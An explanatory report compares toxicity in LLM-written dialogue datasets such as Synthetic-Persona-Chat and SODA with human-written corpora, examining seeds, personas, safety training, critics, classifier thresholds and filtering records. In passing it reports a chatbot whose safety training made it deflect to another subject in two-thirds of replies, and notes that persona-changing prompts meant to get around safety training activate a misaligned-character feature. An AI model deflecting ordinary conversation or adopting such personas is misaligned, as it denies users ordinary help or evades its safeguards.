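# Toxicity in LLM-Generated Dialogue Data Compared with Human-Written Dialogue

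## How toxicity can enter or leave synthetic dialogue

Synthetic dialogue is conversation in which a large language model has written all the turns. Developers use it mainly to train or test chatbots, and classifiers that detect something in a conversation, such as abuse. Before synthetic dialogue, they mainly scraped forums such as Reddit or paid online workers to chat with each other (crowdsourcing). People wrote the dialogue from both sources, and it was sometimes rude. Whether synthetic dialogue is ruder or politer depends a good deal on how developers make it, because abuse can enter the process at several points and leave it at several others.

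The argument for switching to synthetic dialogue is mostly that human dialogue is in short supply. In *SODA*, Kim, Hessel and colleagues (2022) point out that most everyday talk is never recorded, that privacy and the law restrict research on text messages, and that the cost of crowdsourcing keeps crowdsourced datasets small. Their dataset, generated with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, has about 1.5 million conversations, while the human-written sets they compare it with have between 7,000 and 25,000. In *Faithful Persona-based Conversational Dataset Generation with Large Language Models*, Jandaghi, Sheng and colleagues (2023) add that human-written sets are hard to update with new events, products and trends. They built Synthetic-Persona-Chat, a machine-written counterpart to Persona-Chat, a well-known crowdsourced corpus.

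Persona-Chat is a typical crowdsourced dialogue dataset. Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to write 1,155 personas. Each persona was an invented character described in at least five short sentences, such as "I am an artist". They then paired workers at random, gave each a persona, and asked the two to chat naturally and get to know each other in messages of at most 15 words. This produced 10,907 conversations and 162,064 messages. The workers were paid, with a bonus for good conversations, so they had good reason to be civil, and mostly they were. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, ran the same toxicity classifier on human replies from Reddit and from ConvAI2, a version of Persona-Chat. It flagged about four times as large a share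 of the Reddit replies. Xu and colleagues attribute the low rate in ConvAI2 to the workers' instructions not to use toxic language. Because levels of abuse vary so much across human-written dialogue, any comparison with it needs to specify the source of the human data.

### Toxicity, profanity and scores

Many studies take their definition of toxicity from Perspective, a free scoring service. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the discussion. Profanity is a separate category, which Google Cloud's *Moderate text*, the manual for a similar service, defines as obscene or vulgar language such as cursing. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day.

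Profanity and toxicity overlap, but either can occur without the other. "Damn, this soup is good" is profane but not toxic, while "I see you needed help with the easy one again" contains no swear word but is meant to hurt. Toxicity can also depend on context: "Well said" is harmless on its own but harmful as a reply to an insult to somebody's religion.

Removing offensive phrases from a chatbot's training data can prevent most swearing but still leave it producing offensive replies. Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Just Say No*, had crowdworkers mark offensive replies in 2,000 Reddit threads, some written by Reddit users and some by chatbots, and then searched the offensive ones for 378 bad words, phrases and patterns. They found profanity in 66.47% of the Reddit users' offensive replies, but in only 3.35% of those by DialoGPT, a chatbot whose makers had removed threads with offensive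 phrases from its Reddit training data. Yet 179 of DialoGPT's 2,000 replies were offensive, and a word count alone would have missed most of them.

A toxicity classifier gives a text a score from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely the text is to belong to a given category. Google Cloud warns against reading the score as severity, since "The robot punched me" may get a higher score for violence than "The robot slashed me up". Turning scores into counts requires a threshold. If three conversations score 0.15, 0.45 and 0.85, a threshold of 0.8 counts one as toxic and a threshold of 0.4 counts two. A higher threshold counts less harmless banter as toxic but misses cases the classifier is less sure of. Jandaghi and colleagues use bands instead of a single threshold, counting scores below 0.2 as weak, from 0.2 to 0.8 as medium, and above 0.8 as strong. With either method, the counts include the classifier's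 mistakes.

### How toxicity gets in

The first source of toxicity is the model's pretraining text, the large body of mostly web writing from which it learns to predict words. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a series of small models on the same amount of clean web text, adding between 0% and 25% data from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. Without intervention, models trained with more 4chan data produced more toxic text. The researchers then steered the models away from toxicity by shifting activity in 30 of the network's attention heads as the models generated text. This partly reversed the order, and models trained with some 4chan data produced less toxic text than the model trained with none.

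Li and colleagues explain this geometrically. A network represents each concept as a direction in a space of activations, and because it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept *i* as the largest value of |v*ᵢ* · v*ⱼ*| over all other concepts *j*, where each v is a direction of length one. In a toy network, entanglement fell as examples of the concept became more common in the training data. A model trained on more toxic text should therefore have a more distinct direction for toxicity, so that steering against it disturbs other concepts less. The language models in the study had only about a billion parameters, and steering is not the usual form of safety training, so the reversal may not carry over to commercial systems. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model pretrained on toxic text will produce toxic dialogue.

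The text a model is trained on after pretraining also matters. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) further trained existing models on hate speech that another model had rewritten to remove the hate. For GPT2-XL, an old model without safety training, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations would score above 0.5 for toxicity fell from 0.42 to 0.18.

Toxicity can also enter through the seed, the human-written or human-curated material from which the model generates new dialogue. Jandaghi and colleagues put five sample conversations into each prompt, with the speakers' personas, and asked for more like them. Models tend to imitate the text in their prompt, so rude samples can produce rude conversations. Xu and colleagues give some idea of the size of this effect. They had the same models reply to two sets of human conversations, and their classifier flagged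 8.0% of GPT-2's replies to Reddit threads and 2.4% of its replies to the crowdworkers in ConvAI2. In Synthetic-Persona-Chat, the conversations kept after one generation round can serve as samples in the next, so a toxic conversation that is kept could lead to more.

Seed text can describe a quarrel even when its wording is polite. Kim and colleagues start from short statements about social life, have GPT-3.5 expand each into a story of two or three sentences, and then have it write a conversation based on the story. Anger and frustration are among the common keywords of those stories. A conversation between a furious tenant and a landlord would be non-toxic if neither said anything harsh, but it would also be rather unrealistic.

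The persona can affect toxicity more than any of the factors above. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) asked gpt-3.5-turbo, then a model behind ChatGPT, for remarks about countries, religions, professions and other targets. Without a persona, the average toxicity score was 0.11. A single line in the prompt telling the model to speak like "a good person" lowered it to 0.06, and one telling it to speak like "a bad person" raised it to 0.62. Dictator personas averaged 0.40. These figures need care because most of the prompts asked for something bad about the target, and the researchers kept the highest score among five answers. A dialogue between two invented hobbyists about their pets should not be expected to score 0.62.

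Such characters may come from pretraining. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies an internal feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o that responds most strongly to documents quoting morally questionable characters. Among prompts written to get around safety training, those that try to change the character the model is playing activate this feature most. How much a persona raises toxicity also varies by developer. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) found that dictator personas raised toxicity markedly over the default in Qwen and DeepSeek but hardly at all in Hunyuan. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) warns that generated conversations can also carry threats in neutral-sounding language, which surface measures of toxicity may miss.

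### How toxicity gets out

Some toxicity is removed before the dataset's builders see any text. The built-in safety filter is any mechanism in the model or its provider's service that suppresses toxic output. An added filter is a toxicity check that the builders apply to text the model has produced.

Safety training, the further training developers use to discourage harmful answers, is the main built-in limit on toxicity in synthetic dialogue. It can make a model refuse to produce a conversation, and a count of finished conversations won't include these refusals. When Deshpande and colleagues asked gpt-3.5-turbo for toxic remarks without setting a persona, it complied with a probability of only 0.13, compared with 0.96 when its persona was "a bad person". Safety training can also soften what a model writes, which is harder to spot because the conversation stays in the dataset in a milder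 form. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports that safety training weakens models' portrayals of villains and morally ambiguous characters.

Xu and colleagues built an early, crude version of such training. Wherever a classifier flagged a training example, they replaced the reply with a change of subject, such as a proposal to talk about paddleboarding. On Reddit threads, the share of toxic replies fell from 10.0% to 0.9%, but the chatbot now changed the subject in 66.1% of its replies.

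A provider can also screen the traffic with a separate classifier that checks requests, answers or both and blocks any that score too high. Xu and colleagues tested this on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots into abuse. Raters found 55% of the chatbot's replies acceptable without screening, 87.2% with a classifier, and 94.4% with a classifier trained on similar provocations. A dataset builder who gets a bland answer from a commercial service usually cannot tell whether training or screening made it bland.

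Builders may then use a critic, a prompted language model that judges candidate conversations and decides which to keep. Jandaghi and colleagues asked their critic, "Is this conversation toxic? Why?", and discarded the conversations it flagged. The critic used other prompts to compare the remaining candidates on qualities such as depth, coherence and likability, and a majority vote picked the winner. A preference for likable conversations probably makes hostile ones less likely to be chosen, even without a toxicity prompt. However, the critic and the generator were the same language model, so the critic could well share the generator's blind spots.

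Added filters come last. Kim and colleagues ran two classifiers over their conversations, one for situations that call for intervention and one for toxic content, and with the second they discarded anything that scored above 0.5 for violence, hate or sexual explicitness. Jandaghi and colleagues used Perspective to remove strongly toxic conversations before release. Deleting is not the only option. Shao and colleagues generate several rewritten versions of a toxic text and keep the one with the highest value of

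λ(1 − *t*) + (1 − λ)*s*,

where *t* is the version's toxicity score, *s* its similarity in meaning to the original, and λ a weight between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 only cleanliness counts, and at λ = 0 only faithfulness to the original. They apply this to human-written text, but a builder could do the same to synthetic dialogue.

### Three predictions

One way to compare human conversations with synthetic ones generated from the same seeds is to score both sets with the same classifier. The share scoring above the threshold is *h* for the human set and *m* for the synthetic set. Shares are safer than counts because the sets may differ in size.

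If synthetic dialogue inherits toxicity, *m* should be close to *h* at any threshold, and doubling the toxicity of the seeds should about double that of the output. If the process filters toxicity, *m* should be clearly below *h* and should rise much less than proportionally as the seeds become more toxic. The stage at which the gap appears shows which part of the process is responsible. A built-in filter produces a gap in the raw output, before any critic or added filter is applied, while the effect of an added filter appears only when the dataset is compared before and after filtering. If the model amplifies toxicity, *m* should exceed *h*.

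Mixed outcomes are quite likely. For example, a filter that catches only blatant abuse would empty the strong band and leave the medium band near the human level. Matched seeds also matter, because without them a low *m* may only mean that the synthetic dialogues covered milder topics.

Amplification has already happened, on some measures. This is history, from the years before safety training was usual, when developers trained chatbots on forum threads and got the forums' manners back. Microsoft had withdrawn an earlier chatbot, Tay, within a day because of its racist and sexist tweets. Baheti and colleagues found that 42% of human replies on Reddit agreed with an offensive comment and only 13% with a safe one; DialoGPT and GPT-3 had picked up the habit, and were almost twice as likely to agree with offensive comments as with safe ones. *Why So Toxic?* (2022) fed public chatbots messages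 from 4chan, and about 8% of the responses were toxic. Xu and colleagues put humans and chatbots side by side, with these shares of replies flagged by a list of unsafe words and by a classifier:

| Who replied | Reddit threads: word list | Reddit threads: classifier | ConvAI2: word list | ConvAI2: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8.8% | 16.5% | 0.3% | 3.9% |
| Model trained on Reddit | 4.9% | 19.3% | 0.4% | 8.1% |
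| DialoGPT | 0.1% | 21.4% | 0.1% | 4.4% |
| Reddit model after further training on crowdsourced chat | 1.7% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

The classifier rated the Reddit-trained model as somewhat more toxic than people on Reddit threads and about twice as toxic on crowdsourced ones. By the word-list measure, the model swore less than Reddit users, so on Reddit threads the same replies count as amplifying toxicity but filtering profanity. Further training on politer conversation brought the model below the human level on every measure. Xu and colleagues' classifier rated DialoGPT worse than the humans, but the crowdworkers who judged replies for Baheti and colleagues found it less offensive than the humans. The two studies used different threads and different judges, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

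## Toxic and profane conversations in Persona-Chat and its synthetic counterpart

A single model wrote both sides of every conversation in Synthetic-Persona-Chat, whereas the chatbots that Xu and colleagues tested replied to people one message at a time. Jandaghi and colleagues counted the toxic and profane conversations after each generation round. Persona-Chat had 53 strongly toxic conversations, while its synthetic counterpart had 3 after round one and 1 after each of the next two rounds. Jandaghi and colleagues attribute the drop to their model's built-in filter. The drop is much too large to be chance, but their experiments don't establish its cause, because their critic was also discarding toxic conversations from round one onwards.

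### The pipeline

The paper came out in 2023, and a workshop published a revised version in August 2024. Both versions have the same pipeline and toxicity counts.

Jandaghi and colleagues first expanded the set of persona sentences. Persona-Chat has 4,723 of these, such as "I have a doberman". The researchers used BERT, an older language model, to represent each sentence's meaning as a list of numbers, and an algorithm to sort similar sentences into 323 groups. They then showed their generating model three sentences from a group and asked which question those sentences answered. For a group about animals, the question might be "Do you have any pets?" The model wrote more questions like it and then answered them in character, in one short sentence starting with "I" or "My". This brought the total to 10,371 sentences. The paper's examples, such as "I am a great listener" and "My hair is auburn",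 are tame.

Next, they built each character by adding random sentences one at a time, rejecting any that nearly repeated or contradicted a sentence the character already had. To find contradictions, they had the model write the opposite of each sentence, and a separate classifier checked whether the new sentence implied that opposite. For example, a character with "I am a vegan" could not also get "I eat steak every night".

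The dataset has about 20,000 conversations between pairs of characters, and a little over half reuse the persona pairs from Persona-Chat. Nearly every human conversation therefore has a synthetic counterpart between the same two characters. This removes a common objection to such comparisons, that the synthetic speakers had milder things to talk about.

The generator was a language model with 24 billion parameters, which the paper identifies only by its size. After the five sample conversations, each prompt gave the profiles of the new pair and asked for a natural conversation of six or seven turns that did not copy the profiles. The model wrote both parts and was given both profiles, whereas each human worker, according to Zhang and colleagues, knew only their own character and had to find out about the other by asking.

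The critic then judged the candidates with several prompts, which the paper calls "experts":

- The quality experts compared two conversations at a time. On 125 conversations that people had already rated, they picked the better of two between 84% of the time (depth) and 96% (coherence).
- The faithfulness expert looked for contradictions between a conversation and its speakers' profiles. It compared how probable the model found the answer "Yes, there is a contradiction" with and without the conversation in the prompt, and rejected the conversation if that probability rose or if the probability of "No" fell.
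- The toxicity expert rejected conversations it judged toxic. Jandaghi and colleagues report no test of its accuracy, so nobody knows how many toxic conversations it missed or how many harmless ones it threw away.

The researchers ran the whole process three times, and each new round could use conversations that survived the previous one as samples. Most conversations changed little between rounds. Of 200 that the researchers tracked for a test of human-likeness, 79 were different after round two, and 57 changed again in round three. The rounds are therefore more like edited versions of one dataset than three separate datasets, and a count that stays low from one round to the next is partly a count of the same conversations.

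### Counts by round

Perspective supplied the scores. These are the numbers of conversations in each score band, as Jandaghi and colleagues report them:

| Dataset | Toxicity: weak (below 0.2) | Toxicity: medium (0.2–0.8) | Toxicity: strong (above 0.8) | Profanity: weak (below 0.2) | Profanity: medium (0.2–0.8) | Profanity: strong (above 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona-Chat | 10,875 | 4,448 | 53 | 10,891 | 1,676 | 57 |
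| Synthetic, round one | 10,902 | 1,192 | 3 | 10,903 | 340 | 3 |
| Synthetic, round two | 10,900 | 1,096 | 1 | 10,901 | 345 | 1 |
| Synthetic, round three | 10,902 | 1,088 | 1 | 10,902 | 376 | 0 |

The synthetic counts are around 10,900, although the full dataset is almost twice that size. They probably cover only the conversations that reuse Persona-Chat's character pairs. If so, the comparison is fair, but there are no counts for the roughly 9,000 conversations between newly invented characters.

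Nearly all of the change happened in round one, which accounted for 96% of the fall in strong toxicity (50 of 52 conversations), 95% of the fall in strong profanity (54 of 57), and 97% of the fall in medium toxicity. Medium profanity was lowest after round one, at 340 conversations, then rose to 345 and then 376.

The drop from 3 strongly toxic conversations in round one to 1 in round two is no evidence of improvement. If the underlying rate were the same in both rounds, each of the four conversations would be equally likely to fall in either round, and a split at least as uneven as 3 to 1 would occur in 10 cases out of 16. The same calculation for 53 against 3 gives a probability of less than one in a trillion.

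The medium bands contain enough conversations to show smaller changes. Between rounds one and three, the number of conversations with medium toxicity fell by 104, about 2.2 times the typical chance difference between two independent counts of that size. The number with medium profanity rose by 36, about 1.3 times the typical chance difference. Many conversations carried over between rounds, so chance differences should be somewhat smaller than this calculation assumes. The fall in medium toxicity is therefore probably real, and the rise in medium profanity might be. Both changes are small compared with the drop of 3,256 in medium-toxicity conversations in round one.

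Profanity did not keep falling, as it should have if feeding selected conversations back into the prompt cleaned up a dataset. The replaced conversations show no clear improvement in strong toxicity either. If the sample of 200 is typical, round two replaced around 4,300 of the 10,900 conversations, and at most one of the replacements was strongly toxic, compared with 3 in 10,900 (about one in 3,600) in round one. These counts are too small to tell the two rates apart. However, there was very little strong toxicity left for later rounds to remove, and Jandaghi and colleagues designed the feedback to improve quality in general, so this is hardly a failure on their part.

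### Overlapping bands

Persona-Chat has 10,907 conversations, but its three toxicity bands total 15,376, so some conversations must appear in more than one band.

The most likely explanation is that a conversation counts in every band that at least one of its messages reaches, though this is an inference. If someone writes thirteen polite messages and then calls their partner an idiot, the conversation would count in both the weak band and the strong one. The scoring service allowed for this kind of count. Google's reference manual for programmers, *Perspective Comment Analyzer API*, describes an overall score for a text and separate scores for passages within it. The researchers could also have submitted each message separately.

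This explanation implies that 32 of Persona-Chat's conversations had no message scoring below 0.2, which would be odd, since each has a dozen messages or more. Perhaps some requests to the scoring service failed. Alternatively, each band may include the ones above it, so that "weak" means every conversation with a score and "medium" means everything from 0.2 upwards. The comparison between human and synthetic dialogue is much the same either way. In Persona-Chat, 41% of conversations reach the medium toxicity band, compared with 11% in round one and 10% in round three. For medium profanity, the shares are 15%, 3.1% and 3.4%.

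If the unit is indeed the message, length matters, because a longer conversation has more chances to contain something rude. Persona-Chat's conversations average about 15 messages. The synthetic ones average 11.8 turns per speaker, or about 24 messages, since the model evidently ignored the instruction to stop before eight turns. Suppose that each message independently has a probability *p* of scoring in the medium band. Then the share of conversations with at least one such message is

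1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

where *n* is the number of messages. Solving for *p* gives about 3.5% for Persona-Chat and 0.4% for round three. So the fourfold difference between conversations would be almost an eightfold difference between messages. This is a rough estimate. Rude messages tend to come in clusters, and the average length is for the whole synthetic dataset, including the conversations that the counts leave out. But the correction does run in one direction, and the published comparison probably understates how much politer the synthetic speakers were.

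Swearing accounts for only part of the difference. In Persona-Chat, 4,448 conversations reached the medium band for toxicity and 1,676 reached it for profanity, so at least 2,772 reached it for toxicity but not for profanity. Something other than swearing raised the toxicity scores of those conversations, and most of that was also absent from the synthetic counterpart.

### What the flagged conversations look like

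The paper's examples of toxic conversations are much milder than the count of 53 might suggest. In one from Persona-Chat, a worker who has just said "I like bloody stuff" tells their partner, "You are a silly goose." In another, a worker asks why their partner asks so many questions and adds, "Mr. Thomas is dumb."

In the synthetic example, a conversation about working in a restaurant, one speaker loves the team but says the worst part of the job is dealing with the boss, who is "a real jerk." Jandaghi and colleagues removed this conversation before release. Since they removed only conversations that Perspective marked as strongly toxic, it must have scored above 0.8.

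Perspective defines toxicity by whether a remark is likely to make someone leave a discussion, and it is hard to see any of these remarks doing that. "Silly goose" is close to affectionate. The complaint about the boss isn't aimed at the other speaker, and people say such things about their managers every day. Three examples can't represent all the toxic conversations, and researchers may well avoid printing the worst ones. Still, if these are at all typical, the synthetic dataset has lost more teasing, tactlessness and grumbling than abuse. In that case, the 53 strongly toxic conversations are a poor measure of how harmful Persona-Chat was, and part of the fall in toxicity is a loss of ordinary human behaviour.

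Because strongly toxic conversations were deleted before release, a researcher who downloads the dataset and scores it again with Perspective API, while that tool remains in service, should find none. That zero would not show how toxic the model's original output was. The deletion can't explain the main result, though, because Jandaghi and colleagues made their counts beforehand, and by the last round only one of the conversations with a human counterpart was strongly toxic and had to be removed.

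### Whether the built-in filter explains the fall

Jandaghi and colleagues write that the reduction "can be attributed to the built-in toxicity filter of the employed LLM". They don't describe this filter or report how toxic the output was before the critic screened it. Their counts for round one cover conversations that had already passed the toxicity expert, so they reflect the effects of both the generator and the critic.

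An ablation, which removes one component of a system and runs it again to see what changes, would separate the two. Jandaghi and colleagues ran ablations on the critic, generating one round without the quality experts and another without the faithfulness expert, and compared the results with the normal output of round one. They never removed the toxicity expert, and they measured the ablated datasets only for quality, faithfulness and usefulness for training. They also produced a variant of the dataset with a much larger model of 540 billion parameters. Toxicity counts for that variant could have shown whether a different generator would produce as little toxic text, but they did not report any.

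The existing ablations offer some evidence on whether a preference for likable conversations removes the hostile ones. An automated grader, itself a language model, rated the likability of each dataset out of 100. Persona-Chat scored 36.5, round one of the synthetic data scored 93.1, and round one without the quality experts scored 91.9. For appropriateness, a different grader gave Persona-Chat 87.0, round one 96.2, and round one without the quality experts 95.7. Language models may rate text by other language models too generously, so the gap between human and synthetic dialogue is doubtful. The comparison between the two synthetic datasets doesn't have that problem, and it suggests that selection by the quality experts did little to make the conversations agreeable.

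The remaining possible explanations are the toxicity expert and the generator itself. The expert alone could account for the low number of strongly toxic conversations. If the generator had produced them at the same rate as the crowdworkers, there would have been about 53, and the expert would have needed to catch 50 of them, or half a percent of the total output. Any reasonable classifier might manage that, even if the model had no built-in filter.

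The medium band is a different matter. Suppose again that the generator was as rude as the crowdworkers, so that 40.8% of its conversations contained a message in the medium band. Let *r* be the share of these that the critic rejected, with fresh conversations taking their place. To reach the 10.9% in round one, *r* has to satisfy

0.408(1 − *r*) / (1 − 0.408*r*) = 0.109,

which gives *r* ≈ 0.82. The critic would have had to reject more than four fifths of the conversations with a mildly rude message, which is about a third of everything the generator wrote. A model that answers the question "Is this conversation toxic?" with a yes for one in three conversations about pets and hobbies would be remarkably prudish. It is much more likely that the generator wrote fewer such conversations in the first place.

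The claim is better supported for mild rudeness than for the strong toxicity that draws most attention. A toxicity filter could explain why a generator's output is more polite, but at least two other causes are plausible.

The way the model picked its words may have made insults and swear words rarer. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the researchers drew only from the 40 most probable candidates. They also set the "temperature", which controls how random the choice is, to 0.7. This raises every probability to the power 1/0.7 and then rescales them to add up to one. A word that was originally a hundredth as likely as the most probable word becomes about one 720th as likely. Insults and swear words are rarely the most predictable thing to say to a stranger, so these settings would make them rarer. The settings act on how likely a word is, regardless of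 whether it is offensive, so they would also remove many harmless but unlikely words.

The human conversations also took place between two crowdworkers who knew nothing about each other, and strangers can misread a question, lose patience, or make fun of each other. The worker who complained about being asked so many questions was reacting to a real person and to a task that instructed both workers to ask questions. In the synthetic version, one model was asked for an "interesting and natural conversation" and wrote both parts with both profiles in view, so there was no second participant to provoke irritation.

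### Evidence from other models

Later experiments make a built-in filter plausible, at least. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, compared small open models before and after their developers had trained them to follow instructions, a stage that usually includes safety training. They gave each model 2,400 prompts. Of these, 1,000 were a random sample from a standard collection of toxic and non-toxic sentence openings, 1,000 were severely toxic openings from the same collection, and 400 concerned race, gender, age or religion. A classifier for hate speech then scored up to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each answer, with anything above 0.5 counting as toxic. The researchers also trained the finished models a little further on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary questions and tasks with no intentionally toxic content. The shares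 of toxic answers were as follows:

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training | After further training on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |

Instruction training lowered toxicity in all four models, by a factor of about 1.5 to 11. This is the kind of effect Jandaghi and colleagues have in mind, and at the upper end it is nearly large enough to account for their result. However, much of the reduction came from the severely toxic prompts, which have little in common with a request for small talk. On the random sample, toxicity fell in three of the models but rose slightly in Llama-2-7B, from 2.2% to 2.8%.

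The Dolly training is a further reason for caution, because it undid most of the improvement in two of the models and left Gemma-2B more toxic than it was before its developers' instruction training. Training a model on harmless material for another purpose can evidently weaken or remove a filter of this kind. To tell whether a model had a working filter, one therefore needs to know exactly which version the researchers used, not just its parameter count. Hawkins and colleagues also compared models with earlier versions of themselves rather than with people, so their percentages can't be compared directly with the fall from 53 conversations to 3.

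### Why a clean first round matters

In later rounds, the generator could imitate conversations that the critic had already approved. In round one there were none yet, and the five samples in each prompt came from an initial set. Round one was still almost as clean as round three, so whatever kept toxicity out was in place before the feedback began.

This would be strong evidence against inheritance if the initial samples were as rude as Persona-Chat as a whole. If they had been drawn from it at random, about 93% of the prompts would have contained at least one conversation from the medium toxicity band, and roughly 260 of the about 10,900 prompts would have contained a strongly toxic one. A model that imitated its samples faithfully should then have come close to Persona-Chat's own rates.

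Older models did tend to follow their prompts in this way. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a Google language model of that name, describes a test in which the model completed sentences whose openings varied in toxicity. The toxicity of the completions closely followed that of the openings. The paper links this to a common observation that large models are sometimes too strongly influenced by their prompts. A model finishing an insult has less room to change the tone than one that is given five complete conversations and starts a new one between different characters. Even so, if the generator for Synthetic-Persona-Chat had behaved like GLaM and received rude samples, the critic would have had many rude conversations to remove in the first round.

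But Jandaghi and colleagues give no toxicity counts for the initial samples. Researchers generally choose good examples for a prompt, and good examples of small talk are seldom rude. If the initial samples were cleaner than Persona-Chat, the generator may have copied their politeness from the start, and we would expect a clean first round whether the cause was inheritance or filtering. Scoring the initial samples would show how much toxicity the generator could have inherited. Rerunning the first round with deliberately ruder samples and the toxicity expert switched off would then show how much of that toxicity the generator reproduces.

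## What the filtering records of other datasets show

Jandaghi and colleagues did not report toxicity counts from before their critic screened the conversations. For SODA, Kim and colleagues published the share that each filter removed. They generated 2.2 million conversations with GPT-3.5 and kept 1,486,896. Their two safety filters removed about 5%, mostly for involving dangerous situations, which people can discuss politely.

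### SODA's removal rates

The seeds for SODA come from Atomic10x, a large collection of everyday events and what the people involved might want, feel or do. One entry links "PersonX moves a step closer to the goal" with "to take the first step". A template turned this entry into two plain sentences about Madeleine, which became the basis for a story and a conversation about Madeleine and her coach.

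Kim and colleagues give a removal rate for each filter:

| Reason for removal | Share removed |
|---|---|
| Faulty text, such as repetition or missing speaker names | 6.3% |
| Fewer than 4 turns or more than 20 | 5.7% |
| More than two speakers | 11.3% |
| A speaker who is not human, such as a dog or a broomstick | 5.6% |
| Situation needs intervention, according to the Canary safety model | 4.3% |
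| Violence, hate or sexual content, according to the Rewire toxicity classifier | about 1% |
| Seed event missing from the story and conversation | about 5% |

The shares add up to about 39%, but Kim and colleagues dropped only 31% of the conversations, so some probably failed more than one filter. The percentages may also refer to different totals, if later filters ran only on conversations that had passed the earlier ones. Depending on the total, Canary removed between 70,000 and 95,000 conversations, and Rewire between 16,000 and 22,000.

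The Rewire figure is the closest this record comes to a toxicity rate for what GPT-3.5 wrote. It is probably too low even for the categories it covers, because Canary may already have removed many of the violent conversations. It also leaves out insults and profanity, so a conversation in which two flatmates swear at each other, without any violence, hate or sex, might well stay in the dataset. The 1% can't be compared with the 53 strongly toxic conversations in Persona-Chat, both because of this omission and because a different classifier, with a different threshold, identified those 53.

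### Why Canary's figure is about danger

Canary sorts situations by whether they call for caution or for intervention. Kim and colleagues discarded only those that call for intervention, which they describe as "usually critical situations", such as crimes and emergencies. This filter could therefore remove a calm phone call reporting a burglary but would keep a nasty argument that called only for caution.

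The model comes from an earlier project by several of the same researchers, which also produced the ProsocialDialog dataset. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) describes ProsocialDialog as 58,137 dialogues about unethical, problematic, biased and toxic situations, with safety labels on the turns. Toxicity is one of several problems covered, and most of the others depend little on how politely the speakers talk.

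The seeds make dangerous situations likely because Atomic10x covers what people do to each other, including terrible things. If somebody called an ambulance in a seed, the story would contain an emergency, and the conversation very probably would too. A Persona-Chat sentence such as "I have a doberman" doesn't have this effect. The same model would probably have produced far fewer dangerous situations from seeds about pets and hobbies, so the 4.3% reflects Atomic10x at least as much as GPT-3.5.

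The seeds also introduced anger into SODA, and much of it remained after filtering. Kim and colleagues ran an emotion classifier on 10,000 messages each from SODA and two human-written datasets, DailyDialog and BlendedSkillTalk. It labelled 1.75% of the SODA messages as angry, compared with 0.97% in DailyDialog and 1.68% in BlendedSkillTalk. For annoyance, the shares were 2.35% in SODA, 1.41% in DailyDialog and 3.48% in BlendedSkillTalk. The SODA messages came from conversations whose seeds named an emotion, so anger may be rarer in the rest of the dataset. Still, GPT-3.5 evidently wrote angry characters when the story required them.

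A chatbot trained on data without dangerous situations sees few examples of how to respond to them. Kim and colleagues had filtered the worst situations out of SODA, so when they trained their own chatbot on it, they added ProsocialDialog. That dataset includes some similar situations, with sensible replies in which one speaker objects to toxic or unethical remarks.

### Newer datasets

A 2025 dataset shows what instruction-trained models write when their output isn't filtered for toxicity. *Open-Source Large Language Models as Multilingual Crowdworkers* (Njifenjou, Sucal et al., 2025) turned Persona-Chat's instructions to crowdworkers into prompts for open models and generated 493,000 conversations in English and 28 other languages. Two copies of the model, each with its own character, generated each conversation together. This is closer to the original crowdsourcing than Synthetic-Persona-Chat,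 where a single model wrote both sides. The filters checked only for the wrong language, repetition, and unfinished or very short conversations.

Njifenjou and colleagues tried three models for the conversations and had GPT-4o, a larger commercial model, rate 100 conversations per model in each language. On its toxicity scale, 1 meant extremely toxic and 5 meant harmless. In English, the conversations by Gemma and Mistral averaged 5.00, and those by Llama 3.1, which wrote the final dataset, averaged 4.97. Persona-Chat's own conversations averaged 4.90. (The captions on the two sets of Persona-Chat ratings appear to be swapped. If they are correct after all, the figure is 4.95.)

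Without a critic or added filter, the synthetic conversations were at least as clean as the human ones. This supports Jandaghi and colleagues' view that the generator can account for much of the difference. But an average of 4.90 could result from one conversation in ten scoring 4, which means "not really" toxic on this scale. The human data contained hardly any toxicity to remove.

GPT-4o also seems a poor judge of mild toxicity. Thirty volunteers rated 219 of the conversations, in five languages, and gave them an average of 4.70. GPT-4o gave all of them a 5. The volunteers may have noticed unpleasantness that GPT-4o missed, or they may have been reluctant to give full marks. Either way, identical ratings can show that serious abuse is rare, but they can't be used to rank three models that all write polite small talk.

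For *Conversation Chronicles*, Jang, Boo and Kim (2023) used short stories from SODA as seeds and had ChatGPT write a million conversations, in series of five between the same two people. They then removed what OpenAI's Moderation classifier flagged as harmful, but they give no number in their account of this step. A low number would be hard to interpret because SODA had already been cleaned with Canary and Rewire, and the speakers were classmates, neighbours, married couples and the like.

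Three years later, Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-SFT*, rebuilt the SODA process in French, German, Italian and Spanish with an open model, Mistral Small. A second model, from the Qwen3 family, cleaned and formatted the text and filtered out profanity. They report generating 12,000 dialogues per language before this step, and the finished dataset has between 11,999 and 12,001 in each. If the first figure refers to the raw output, filtering barely changed the number of dialogues. There may have been little profanity to remove, the second model may have rewritten offending lines, or the researchers may have replaced deleted dialogues. The paper doesn't report how many dialogues were flagged, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

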